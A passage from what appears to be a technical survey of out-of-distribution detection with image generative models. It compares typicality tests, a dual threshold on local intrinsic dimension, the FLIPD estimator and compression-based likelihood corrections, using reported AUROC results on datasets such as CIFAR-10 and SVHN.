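| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 1, 0, 2 |
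| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 1, 1, 1 |

With batches of ten images, the typicality test easily separates the dataset pairs that a single threshold could not. When Glow is trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejects every batch of ten house numbers and about one in a hundred batches of ordinary photographs. With batches of two, it misses more than half of the house numbers. It also misses most of the MNIST digits at that batch size when Glow is trained on FashionMNIST.

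The PixelCNN never detects NotMNIST, because its likelihoods for letters and for clothing overlap almost completely. The VAE detects the same letters in 99 percent of pairs. Detection therefore depends on the model as well as the two datasets.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejects only about 20 percent of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contains 150 images. The photographs in the two datasets look alike, and a large batch can reveal a difference only if the average likelihoods differ. Nalisnick and colleagues mistakenly attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the datasets have no classes in common. The test does worse with a Glow model trained on CelebA faces. This model gives nearly the same likelihoods to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the average for these outliers is even closer to $\hat{H}$ than the average for unseen faces, so no choice of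 $\epsilon$ could reject the outliers without also rejecting the faces.

The theory suggests that the typicality test may do worse when the training data are varied. The log-volume of the typical set is at most about the model's entropy, so a model with higher entropy can have a larger typical set, with more room for outliers. This could explain the ImageNet model's difficulty with CIFAR-10, but so could the similarity between the two sets of photographs.

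### Comparison with other batch tests

Nalisnick and colleagues also ran several established statistical tests at the same intended false alarm rate. Two of them compare a batch's likelihoods with those of the training data. Student's t-test, which compares averages, performed almost identically to the typicality test, rejecting 44 percent of two-image SVHN batches under the CIFAR-10 model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, rejected nothing at $M = 2$ because two values give little information about a distribution's shape. But it did best on the hardest pair of colour datasets, rejecting 89 percent of CIFAR-10 batches under the ImageNet model at $M = 25$.

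Two further tests, maximum mean discrepancy and kernelized Stein discrepancy, use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Here the kernel compared the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, which contain information that the likelihood alone lacks. Under the PixelCNN at $M = 25$, both tests rejected at least 99 percent of NotMNIST batches, while the typicality test rejected 1 percent. But they rejected only 59 and 70 percent of the MNIST batches, all of which the typicality test rejected. The Stein test also rejected none of the NotMNIST batches under Glow. Both tests required too much computation to run on the colour images.

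The annulus method applies the Gaussian example directly. A normalizing flow maps each image to a latent vector that should follow a standard Gaussian, so the method measures how far the vector lies from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. Choi and colleagues devised it as a baseline, and Nalisnick and colleagues added a bootstrap threshold. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 9, 19 and 35 percent of SVHN batches at the three batch sizes, far fewer than the typicality test. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it never rejected MNIST but caught 96 percent of NotMNIST pairs, compared with 8 percent for the typicality test.

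The misses probably have two causes. First, real flows don't map images to the radius the theory requires. Choi and colleagues found that Glow maps CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, all below the expected 55.4. Second, the radius doesn't include the log-determinant in the change-of-variables formula, and that term accounts for most of SVHN's likelihood advantage.

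Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models and scored each image by the mean of its log-likelihoods minus their variance, so that images on which the models disagreed would score lower. This score easily beat the annulus method, which they called puzzling because the score does not account for typicality. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With their own five models, SVHN scored at least as high as CIFAR-10.

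The radius is also an incomplete check of whether a vector looks like Gaussian noise. A vector of 3,072 ones has a length of exactly $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, so it passes. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) instead treat the coordinates of one latent vector as thousands of separate draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. They test whether the values have the right distribution and whether neighbouring coordinates are correlated. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this test gives an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. The test still rejects some CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the model does not map those backgrounds to Gaussian noise.

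### Results on single images

Bomatter and colleagues also compared the single threshold with the typicality test on individual images, using the same models for both. The models were continuous normalizing flows, which transform noise into images gradually instead of layer by layer. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Outliers | Single threshold | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
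| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 |

The typicality test does much better than the single threshold when outliers have likelihoods that are too high, but slightly worse when their likelihoods are low. The same pattern appears when the outliers are CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage. Blurring raises the likelihood, and the typicality test raises the AUROC for Gaussian blur from 0.20 to 0.68. For frost, which lowers the likelihood, the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.71. Across 19 kinds of damage, the average AUROC rises from 0.59 to 0.69.

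With the CIFAR-10 model, the test does worse than guessing at detecting CelebA faces. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images are widely spread, while those of the faces cluster nearer the middle, so a random face tends to look more typical than a random CIFAR-10 image. Even in the comparison with SVHN, the images the test ranks as most unusual are CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. The Gaussian example doesn't show this problem because its log-densities vary little compared with how far they are below the log-density at the peak.

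Better density models may help. In *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) applied the typicality test to single images with cascaded diffusion models, which model a coarse version of an image first and then add finer detail. The likelihood of such a model normally covers all the intermediate versions as well as the final image. Li et al. split images into scales with volume-preserving transformations, so the joint likelihood of the scales equals the likelihood of the image.

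Li and colleagues' two cascaded models, trained on CIFAR-10, reached AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.71 against SVHN, compared with the 0.53 they list for an ordinary diffusion model and 0.46 for an earlier typicality test. Both cascaded models perfectly separated CIFAR-10 images from single-colour images and from random noise. They also fit CIFAR-10 better than the ordinary diffusion model, at 2.35 and 2.36 bits per dimension instead of 2.49. But Li and colleagues give no single-threshold result for the cascaded models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the test and how much from the models. Even at an AUROC of 0.74, about a quarter of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image are ranked in the wrong order.

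### Why reject the most probable inputs?

In the Gaussian example, points near the centre almost never occur, but their rarity doesn't imply that a detector should reject them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of what to accept.

Their example is a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. In 100 tosses, the typical sequences have about 75 heads, so they don't include the most probable single sequence, 100 heads. Replacing one typical sequence, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size but higher probability, because 100 heads is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the sequence it replaced. If the set to accept should be small and contain nearly all the probability, the new set is a better choice than the typical set. The typical set is distinguished by having members that are almost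 equally probable, but OOD detection doesn't require that property.

This argument refutes the claim that typicality follows from probability alone. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable, so improbability cannot justify rejecting one. Most people who saw 100 heads would still reasonably suspect the coin, because they have an idea of what else might have produced the data. A two-headed coin would produce 100 heads every time, but no comparably simple alternative favours one particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails.

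Whether an upper limit on likelihood helps also depends on the outliers. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) confirms that plain likelihood is the best detector of uniformly distributed outliers. In the Gaussian example, the ball of radius 54 inside the shell takes up less than $10^{-60}$ of the volume that the single threshold accepts. Uniform outliers would essentially never land in it, so an upper limit would achieve nothing. An upper limit is useful for images because many real outliers receive very high likelihoods.

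Zhang and colleagues add that if the true distributions of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap, no test can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model can outperform the right one at detection. To show the second point, they treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution and trained another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit the samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension, against 3.45 for the first) but separated them from CelebA faces better (an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96).

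These consequences are real but not especially damaging. Overlap between two distributions makes a perfect test impossible, but the error rate can still be negligible. For example, two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 overlap everywhere, but in 3,072 dimensions their samples lie in shells of radius 55.4 and 27.7, so a test based on distance from the center would practically never confuse them.

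Their alternative explanation for the test's success is more persuasive. Suppose the model mistakenly assigns high densities to images of house numbers, when the correct density is zero. The log-likelihoods of these images will then be further from the training average than those of new in-distribution images, so a test of that distance will detect them. On this account, the typicality test compensates for a known error in the model, and explaining its success requires no claim about the typical set of the true distribution.

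### Entropy from data or from samples

A comparison of two entropy estimates supports that interpretation. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood of the training data nearly always worked as well as or better than that of images sampled from the model, even though samples are the obvious choice for finding the model's own typical set. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test based on training data rejected 69 percent of NotMNIST batches at $M = 10$ and all of them at $M = 25$, while the test based on samples rejected none at either size. With Glow trained on ImageNet, using samples instead of training data reduced the detection rate for pairs of SVHN images from 78 to 29 percent.

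With a perfect model, the centre of the accepted range would be the same whether it was estimated from training data or from the model's own samples. With an imperfect one, the average negative log-likelihood of in-distribution data includes the model's mismatch with the data and can differ greatly from the model's own entropy. Generated images often have much lower likelihoods than real ones, so using them to estimate the centre can misplace it. Suppose training images average 1,000 nats of negative log-likelihood and held-out batches fall between 950 and 1,050. A test centred on the training average accepts that range. If generated images average 1,200 nats and the test is centred there instead, the held-out batches differ from the centre by 150 to 250 nats, so the bootstrap sets $\epsilon$ near 250 and the test accepts everything from 950 to 1,450. This includes outliers that average 1,300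 nats, which the test centred on the training average would reject.

This would explain why the test stopped detecting NotMNIST, if the letters have lower likelihoods than the clothing images, and why samples gave the better result only for pairs of MNIST images, which have higher likelihoods than the clothing. It doesn't explain the drop for SVHN, which would require generated images to have higher likelihoods than real ones on average. Nalisnick and colleagues mainly blame the wider spread of likelihoods among generated images and expect better generators to narrow the gap.

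In either case, the version of the test that works best checks whether an input's score is close to those the model usually gives in-distribution inputs, regardless of what the model would generate, so it may well reject the model's own samples. Whether those in-distribution inputs come from training or held-out data matters much less. When Bomatter and colleagues switched to held-out data, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.790 to 0.803, and for CelebA it barely changed.

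Centring the test on real data does not correct for every error in the model. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) trained five models on samples from a known density, a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. Each model had the same form as the true density and could in principle have matched it, but each covered the 20 clusters with only about 12 of its components and put high density in the empty space between clusters. Nearly all true samples were typical under every model, so false alarms were rare. However, only about 40 percent of each model's samples were typical under the true distribution. Outliers in the gaps between clusters could therefore pass the typicality test as easily as they pass the single threshold.

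The five models made different mistakes, and most samples from one were not typical under the others. Laine and Tomlin therefore propose accepting an input only if it is typical under every model in an ensemble. This requires training several models, and five tests that each reject 5 percent of in-distribution inputs could together reject as many as 25 percent, unless each test uses a looser threshold.

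## A second threshold on local intrinsic dimension

The typicality test can reject ordinary images merely because their likelihoods are high. Kamkari and colleagues instead propose a dual-threshold rule, which keeps the original threshold on the log-likelihood and adds one on local intrinsic dimension (LID). LID is the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while staying where the model concentrates its probability. The rule accepts an input with a very high likelihood as long as its LID is also high enough.

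They start from the puzzle that a CIFAR-10 model can give house numbers such high densities and still not generate them.

### Density, volume and probability

The probability of a small region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a region of high density can hold almost no probability if it is small enough. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, one for the in-distribution inputs and one for the outliers. The in-distribution component is shaped like a sheet, with a large standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny one, $\varepsilon$, in the third, while the outlier component is shaped like a thread, with $\sigma$ in only one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two.

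Let $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, give the sheet a weight of 0.99 and the thread a weight of 0.01, and place them far apart. The peak density of a three-dimensional Gaussian is $(2\pi)^{-3/2} \approx 0.0635$ divided by the product of its standard deviations, so

$$p(\mu_{\text{sheet}}) \approx \frac{0.99 \times 0.0635}{1 \times 1 \times 0.001} \approx 62.9, \qquad p(\mu_{\text{thread}}) \approx \frac{0.01 \times 0.0635}{0.001 \times 1 \times 0.001} \approx 635.$$

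The model draws one sample in a hundred from the thread, but the thread's peak density is about ten times the sheet's. A single likelihood threshold would fail badly here, with an AUROC of 0.08, because a random point from the thread has a higher density than a random point from the sheet about 92 percent of the time.

Dividing each component's weight by its peak density gives a measure of its volume: 0.0157 for the sheet and 0.0000157 for the thread. In general,

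$$\text{volume} \approx (2\pi)^{3/2}\, \varepsilon^3 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{LID}},$$

where the LID is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Each additional wide direction multiplies the volume by $\sigma/\varepsilon$, here 1,000. Images have thousands of dimensions, so a much milder ratio can have an enormous effect. If the wide directions were only twice as wide as the narrow ones, having 100 fewer of them would still shrink the volume by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

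This also suggests why only simpler outliers score too high. Suppose the training data lie on the thread and the outliers on the sheet. For the sheet to match the thread's peak density, its weight would have to be 1,000 times the thread's. Nearly every sample would then be an outlier, which doesn't happen with image models. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that a model that closely fits its training distribution can give outliers very high densities only if they have a lower LID than the training data.

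### How LID relates to probability

In geometry, the LID of a point is the dimension of the manifold that contains it. A manifold is a smooth curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A point on a circle has an LID of 1 and a point on the surface of a sphere has an LID of 2, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

LID also determines how quickly probability accumulates around a point. Let $B_r(x)$ be a ball of radius $r$ centred on $x$. Then

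$$\text{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\partial \log P\big(B_r(x)\big)}{\partial \log r}.$$

Doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the probability inside it if the data lie on a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. The sheet and the thread show the effect:

| Radius of the ball | Probability around the sheet's centre | Probability around the thread's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 |
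| 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.0068 |

The thread's higher density still gives it more probability than the sheet in the smallest ball. Once the radius exceeds about 0.016, the sheet has more, and at radius 1 it has 57 times as much. A low LID therefore means little probability nearby only if the ball is large enough.

The radius can't be too small either. The two Gaussians have some thickness in every direction, so in a ball much smaller than 0.001 both look three-dimensional. A normalizing flow's density also fills the whole space, so taking the radius to zero would give every image the same LID. A useful estimate therefore has to ignore the directions in which the density is very thin.

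### Estimating LID with a flow

To estimate the LID of an image, Kamkari and colleagues compute the flow's Jacobian $J_f(z)$ at the latent vector $z$ that produces the image. The Jacobian maps a tiny sphere around $z$ to an ellipsoid around the image. The lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are proportional to the Jacobian's singular values. A large singular value corresponds to a direction in which the image can vary, and one close to zero to a direction that the flow has squashed almost flat. The estimate is the number of singular values $s_i$ above a cutoff $\tau$:

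$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \#\{\, i : s_i(x) > \tau \,\}.$$

A flow that produced the sheet from a standard Gaussian could have singular values of 1, 1 and 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.01, the estimated dimension would be 2. A flow for colour images of the usual size has 3,072 singular values, and none is exactly zero because the flow is invertible.

The likelihood also depends on these singular values, since their product is the absolute determinant in the change-of-variables formula. Squashing a direction shrinks its singular value, which raises the density and, once the value drops below the cutoff, also lowers the LID. But the LID depends only on how many singular values exceed the cutoff, not on their product, so two images with similar likelihoods can have different LIDs.

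### Estimating LID with a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no single Jacobian of this kind, but it learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data with respect to the input. Close to a manifold, the score points back towards it at a right angle. If scores computed around an image cover all the directions that lead off the manifold, the remaining directions must lie along it. Stanczuk and colleagues turned this into an estimator in 2022, and Kamkari and colleagues adapted it:

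1. Make $k$ noisy copies of the image by running the first part of the diffusion process independently each time. $k$ must exceed the number of dimensions $d$.
2. Compute the score at each copy and add half of the copy itself. The addition compensates for the way these models shrink an image as they add noise.
3. Put the resulting vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix.
4. Count the matrix's singular values above a cutoff $\tau$. This number, the numerical rank, estimates how many directions lead off the manifold.
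5. Subtract it from $d$.

Around the sheet, nearly all the scores would point along its one thin direction, so the rank would be 1 and the estimated LID would be 2.

Stanczuk and colleagues designed their estimator for models that add noise without shrinking the image. When Kamkari and colleagues tried such a model, the dual-threshold rule reached an AUROC of 0.855 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.944 for the kind of model they adopted. They suspect the lower score comes from less reliable likelihoods. The addition in step 2, which they call ad hoc, hardly changes the estimates.

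### Calibrating the cutoff

The flow's estimate is 0 for every image if $\tau$ is far too high, and $d$ if it is far too low. Kamkari and colleagues found no single value that worked well on all datasets, so they calibrate $\tau$ for each model with local principal component analysis (local PCA). This older method takes the nearest neighbours of a training image and counts the directions in which they vary more than negligibly. It needs neighbours from the same distribution, so it can't measure the LID of an outlier, but it can estimate the average LID of the training data.

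They choose 80 training images at random and adjust $\tau$ by binary search, in 50 steps, until the model's average LID for those images matches the average from local PCA. The procedure uses no outliers. These are the flow's AUROCs with two fixed cutoffs and with the calibrated one:

| Cutoff | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.961 | 0.730 |
| $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.957 | 0.737 |
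| Calibrated by local PCA | 0.951 | 0.936 |

Calibration turns a mediocre detector of house numbers into a good one and costs almost nothing on the greyscale pair.

The calibrated estimates may not match the true dimension. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested local PCA on data from a 900-dimensional manifold. With 200 neighbours per point, the average error was 891, so the estimated dimension was about 9. Matching an average that may be that inaccurate can still help, because detection requires only that outliers have lower estimates than in-distribution inputs.

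### The dual-threshold rule

With a likelihood threshold $\psi_L$ and an LID threshold $\psi_{\text{LID}}$, the rule is

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } \log p(x) \ge \psi_L \text{ and } \widehat{\text{LID}}(x) \ge \psi_{\text{LID}}; \text{ otherwise reject it.}$$

This leaves three cases:

- The likelihood is low. The rule rejects the input whatever its LID, because the density around it is too low for the region to hold much probability.
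- The likelihood is high but the LID is low. The rule rejects the input, because the high density probably covers only a tiny volume.
- Both are high. The rule accepts the input.

Only the second case differs from the single-threshold test. Both conditions are necessary because, under a model of MNIST digits, clothing images have a higher LID than the digits and can be detected only by their low likelihood.

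### Results

The table gives the AUROCs that Kamkari and colleagues report for the dual-threshold rule and two competing detectors. The dual-threshold rule's AUROC is based on the best threshold pairs found using the outliers being tested, so adding the second threshold can hardly lower it.

| Trained on | Outliers | Dual threshold, flow | Dual threshold, diffusion | Reconstruction, diffusion | Normalized autoencoder |
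|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.855 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.864 | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.936 | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.630 | 0.887 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.948 |
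| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.965 |

On the two best-known failures, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST, the rule turns an almost completely reversed ranking into a good one with both flows and diffusion models. With models trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, it also does well with the flow, scoring 0.949, but scores only 0.747 with the diffusion model.

Other pairs remain difficult. The flow's AUROC is 0.562 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 0.491 for CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small, varied photographs, and 0.596 for FashionMNIST against EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The diffusion model does no better on any of the three. These outliers probably have LIDs too similar to those of the training data. CIFAR-100 photographs are not generally simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a test for unusually simple inputs gives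 little reason to reject them. On CelebA, the second threshold raises the flow's AUROC from 0.391 to 0.655, which is still too low for a usable detector.

To rule out poor model fit as the explanation, Kamkari and colleagues also replaced the real in-distribution images with images generated by the models. The flow's AUROC was 0.999 for generated FashionMNIST images against MNIST and 0.950 for generated CIFAR-10 images against SVHN. It was also 0.999 for generated MNIST digits against clothing, but the two thresholds must have worked differently there. Generated digits have lower likelihoods than clothing, so they must have higher LIDs for the LID threshold to separate them. Real digits have lower LIDs than clothing. Thresholds set on real digits would therefore reject most generated ones for their low likelihood. The result shows that likelihood and LID together are enough to separate the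 images, but not that the same thresholds work for both real and generated digits.

### Reconstruction and the normalized autoencoder

The reconstruction detector adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The dual-threshold rule with a diffusion model scores higher than reconstruction on five of the eight pairs, but two of those differences are 0.001, and both methods average 0.931. Reconstruction is helped by a separate network that other researchers had already trained to measure image similarity.

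Reconstruction error can also be lower on outliers than on the training data. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why with a decomposition much like the one that separates entropy from mismatch. The average error on outliers minus the average error on in-distribution inputs equals the difference in how hard the two are to denoise, plus a mismatch term that is never negative. If the outliers are easy enough to denoise, the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, and the model reconstructs them more accurately than its training data.

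The normalized autoencoder is an energy-based model, which gives each input a score proportional to its probability without computing the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Its designers built it for OOD detection and accepted somewhat lower quality in the images it generates. It averages 0.961 over the eight pairs, and most of its advantage comes from CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where it scores 0.887 and every other method in the table scores below 0.66. The dual-threshold rule beats it on four pairs, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using a general-purpose diffusion model.

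More recent diffusion detectors have improved on some of the weak pairs. Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are to small changes in the input. With a CIFAR-10 model, they report AUROCs of 0.986 against SVHN, 0.872 against CelebA and 0.876 against CIFAR-100. They did not test the dual-threshold rule, and their diffusion models may differ in quality from those of Kamkari and colleagues, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Their detector does worse with a CIFAR-100 model, reaching 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA.

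### Where the argument is heuristic

Kamkari and colleagues present the link between LID and volume as an intuition carried over from the Gaussian mixture. A real image model has curved manifolds and is not limited to one large width and one tiny one, so a low LID makes a tiny volume possible but does not guarantee it.

Density and LID also don't determine how much probability the model gives a region. If the thread's weight in the mixture rises from 0.01 to 0.5, its density rises fiftyfold and half of all samples now come from it, but its LID and volume stay the same. If the training data looked like this, an LID threshold with a low false alarm rate would have to accept points with an LID of 1, and would therefore also accept outliers from any other thread. The rule therefore works best when nearly all the training data have a higher LID than the outliers.

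The argument also assumes that the outliers' manifold and the training data's manifold do not overlap. This is plausible for photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues also argued. But it does not explain why a model would place a narrow region of high density around house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier work on local features to explain this for flows, and they suppose that diffusion models behave similarly.

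Their derivation of the formula for how probability grows in a small ball was also approximate. They replaced the ball with a Gaussian of similar size, which is reasonable in high dimensions, and then used a known result about adding Gaussian noise to data on a manifold. This gave the LID plus a constant that depends on neither the model nor the input. In *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) proved that the formula holds exactly, without the constant, for any smooth manifold on which the density is continuous and positive at the point in question. The proof also covers collections of separate manifolds with different dimensions. It applies only to distributions that lie entirely on manifolds. A flow's density fills the whole space, so for a flow the formula remains an approximation at a suitable scale.

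### FLIPD, a better-founded estimator

The matrix of scores is slow to compute, and Kamkari and colleagues noted that its LID estimates for images differ greatly from those of established methods. In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024), largely the same group replaced the matrix with a formula called FLIPD.

Blur a distribution on a manifold by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\eta$, and call the blurred density $p_\eta$. The noise spreads the probability over a thickness proportional to $\eta$ in each of the $d - \text{LID}$ directions that lead off the manifold, so for small $\eta$ the density at a point on the manifold is proportional to $\eta^{\text{LID} - d}$. Plotting $\log p_\eta(x)$ against $\log \eta$ gives a slope of $\text{LID} - d$. An earlier method, LIDL, measured this slope by training a separate flow at each of several noise levels.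 FLIPD obtains it from one diffusion model through the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates:

$$\text{FLIPD}(x) = d + \eta^2\left[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 \log p_\eta(x) + \lVert\nabla \log p_\eta(x)\rVert^2\right].$$

The gradient is the score, and the trace sums the score's rates of change along each coordinate. With noise of 0.01, the estimates at the centres of the sheet and the thread are 2.01 and 1.02. With noise of 0.0001, which is smaller than the thickness of either object, they rise to 2.99 and 2.98. The method therefore requires choosing a noise level instead of the cutoff $\tau$.

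On artificial data with known dimensions, FLIPD was far more accurate than the rank of the score matrix. For a mixture of flat 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional pieces in 800 dimensions, Kamkari and colleagues report average errors of 14.3 for FLIPD and 715 for the rank, which was close to 800 for every point. They computed the rank with Stanczuk and colleagues' original cutoff, not one calibrated by local PCA, so the comparison understates how well the rank can work in the dual-threshold rule. FLIPD also ranked the points correctly by dimension in every mixture they tried. On a 32 × 32 colour image, it took 0.13 seconds, compared with 10.8 for the rank.

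Local intrinsic dimension was harder to estimate for images. The estimates changed with the architecture of the diffusion model, and the automatic method for choosing the noise level failed with the convolutional networks that generate good images. The ranking of images still made sense, with plain ones at the bottom and detailed ones at the top, and its correlation with compressed file size was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets. The paper mentions OOD detection only as a hoped-for use.

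The original proof that FLIPD converges to the LID covered only flat manifolds. Leung and colleagues extended it to smooth curved manifolds and to collections of them separated by some minimum distance. Their proof also showed that the negative dimensions FLIPD sometimes gives can only come from errors in the learned score.

Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, worked out how accurate the method can be at a fixed noise level $\eta$. On a regular manifold of dimension $m$, the systematic error is at most of order $\eta^2$, so halving the noise cuts the bound to a quarter. But the squared sampling error from $n$ training examples is of order $1/(n\eta^m)$, so halving the noise also multiplies this error by $2^m$. On a 10-dimensional manifold, keeping the same precision would then take about a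 thousand times as many examples. No estimator can improve on this rate. Their analysis does not cover the errors of a trained neural network or manifolds whose dimension varies from place to place.

Those network errors can be large. Osada trained diffusion models on curved 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional manifolds in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The average error was 1,241 for FLIPD and 2,986 for the score matrix. FLIPD sums contributions from all 3,072 directions, so small errors in the thousands of directions that lead off the manifold add up and outweigh the contributions of the few that lie along it. Osada's alternative counts directions instead, by applying a smooth cutoff to the second derivatives of the log-density, which are close to zero along the manifold and close to $-1/\eta^2$ off it. This reduced the average error to 5.2. Osada used the method to find generated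 images that copy a training image, with an AUROC of 0.999, but did not apply it to the dual-threshold rule.

### Outliers with a high LID

These proofs concern points on the manifold, and an outlier may lie off it. Suppose a diffusion model had learned the score perfectly and an outlier lay at a small distance $h$ from the training data's manifold. The blurred density there would contain an extra factor of $e^{-h^2/2\eta^2}$, and differentiating it would add $h^2/\eta^2$ to the FLIPD estimate. At a distance of 0.1, with noise of 0.01, the estimate would be about 100 too high. The LID threshold would accept such an outlier, so the likelihood threshold would have to reject it. Low LID identifies house numbers only because the model mistakenly places a thin ridge of density beneath them. A better estimator applied to a better model could therefore make the LID threshold less useful and the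 likelihood threshold more reliable.

Abnormal images can have a high LID. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, generated 128 images of hands and had people mark those with missing, extra or deformed fingers. They estimated LID from the model's error in predicting the noise added to an image, a method from *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025). The model can predict noise that pushes an image off the manifold, but noise along the manifold looks like ordinary variation, so the remaining squared error is roughly the number of directions along it. The malformed hands had higher LIDs than the correct ones, and LID separated the two groups better than the two other measures they tried. The model generated these images, so they are not outliers in the usual sense, but a threshold that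 rejects only low LIDs would accept them.

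## Comparing the likelihood with a reference

A plain image gets a high likelihood from almost any image model. A high likelihood is therefore better evidence of familiarity if it exceeds what a more general model would give the same image. Kamkari and colleagues write corrections based on this comparison in a common form,

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) + w\,m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is a correction term and $w$ is its weight. The detector rejects inputs with low scores. Usually $m(x) = -\log r(x)$, where $r$ is the density or probability under a reference model. With $w = 1$, the score is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio $p_\theta(x)/r(x)$.

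### Compressed length

Serrà and colleagues losslessly compress each image and add its compressed length in bits, $L(x)$, to its base-2 log-likelihood. A code of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so the compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images.

In this example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns likelihoods to an image of a house number and a photograph. The log-likelihoods below are close to the averages for Glow, but the compressed lengths are hypothetical.

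| Image | Log-likelihood (bits) | Compressed length (bits) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number (outlier) | −7,300 | 7,000 | −300 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | −10,600 | 12,200 | 1,600 |

The likelihood alone puts the house number 3,300 bits above the photograph. But the photograph takes 5,200 more bits to compress, so after the correction it ranks 1,900 bits above the house number. The order reverses once $w$ exceeds 3,300/5,200, or about 0.63.

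A positive score means the trained model describes the image in fewer bits than the compressor does. Serrà and colleagues suggest that zero could therefore be the threshold, without calibration, but they only rank images in their experiments and don't test this threshold.

Using FLIF, a modern compressor, as the reference raises the AUROC of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 rises only from 0.526 to 0.535. The choice of compressor can matter a great deal. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, Glow reaches 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

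Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models work better. With PNG, they give AUROCs against SVHN of 0.783 for the middle-sized model and 0.950 for the largest. But another of their tables lists 0.950 as the FLIF result and 0.787 as the PNG result. If that table is right, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the middle one with PNG.

### A background model

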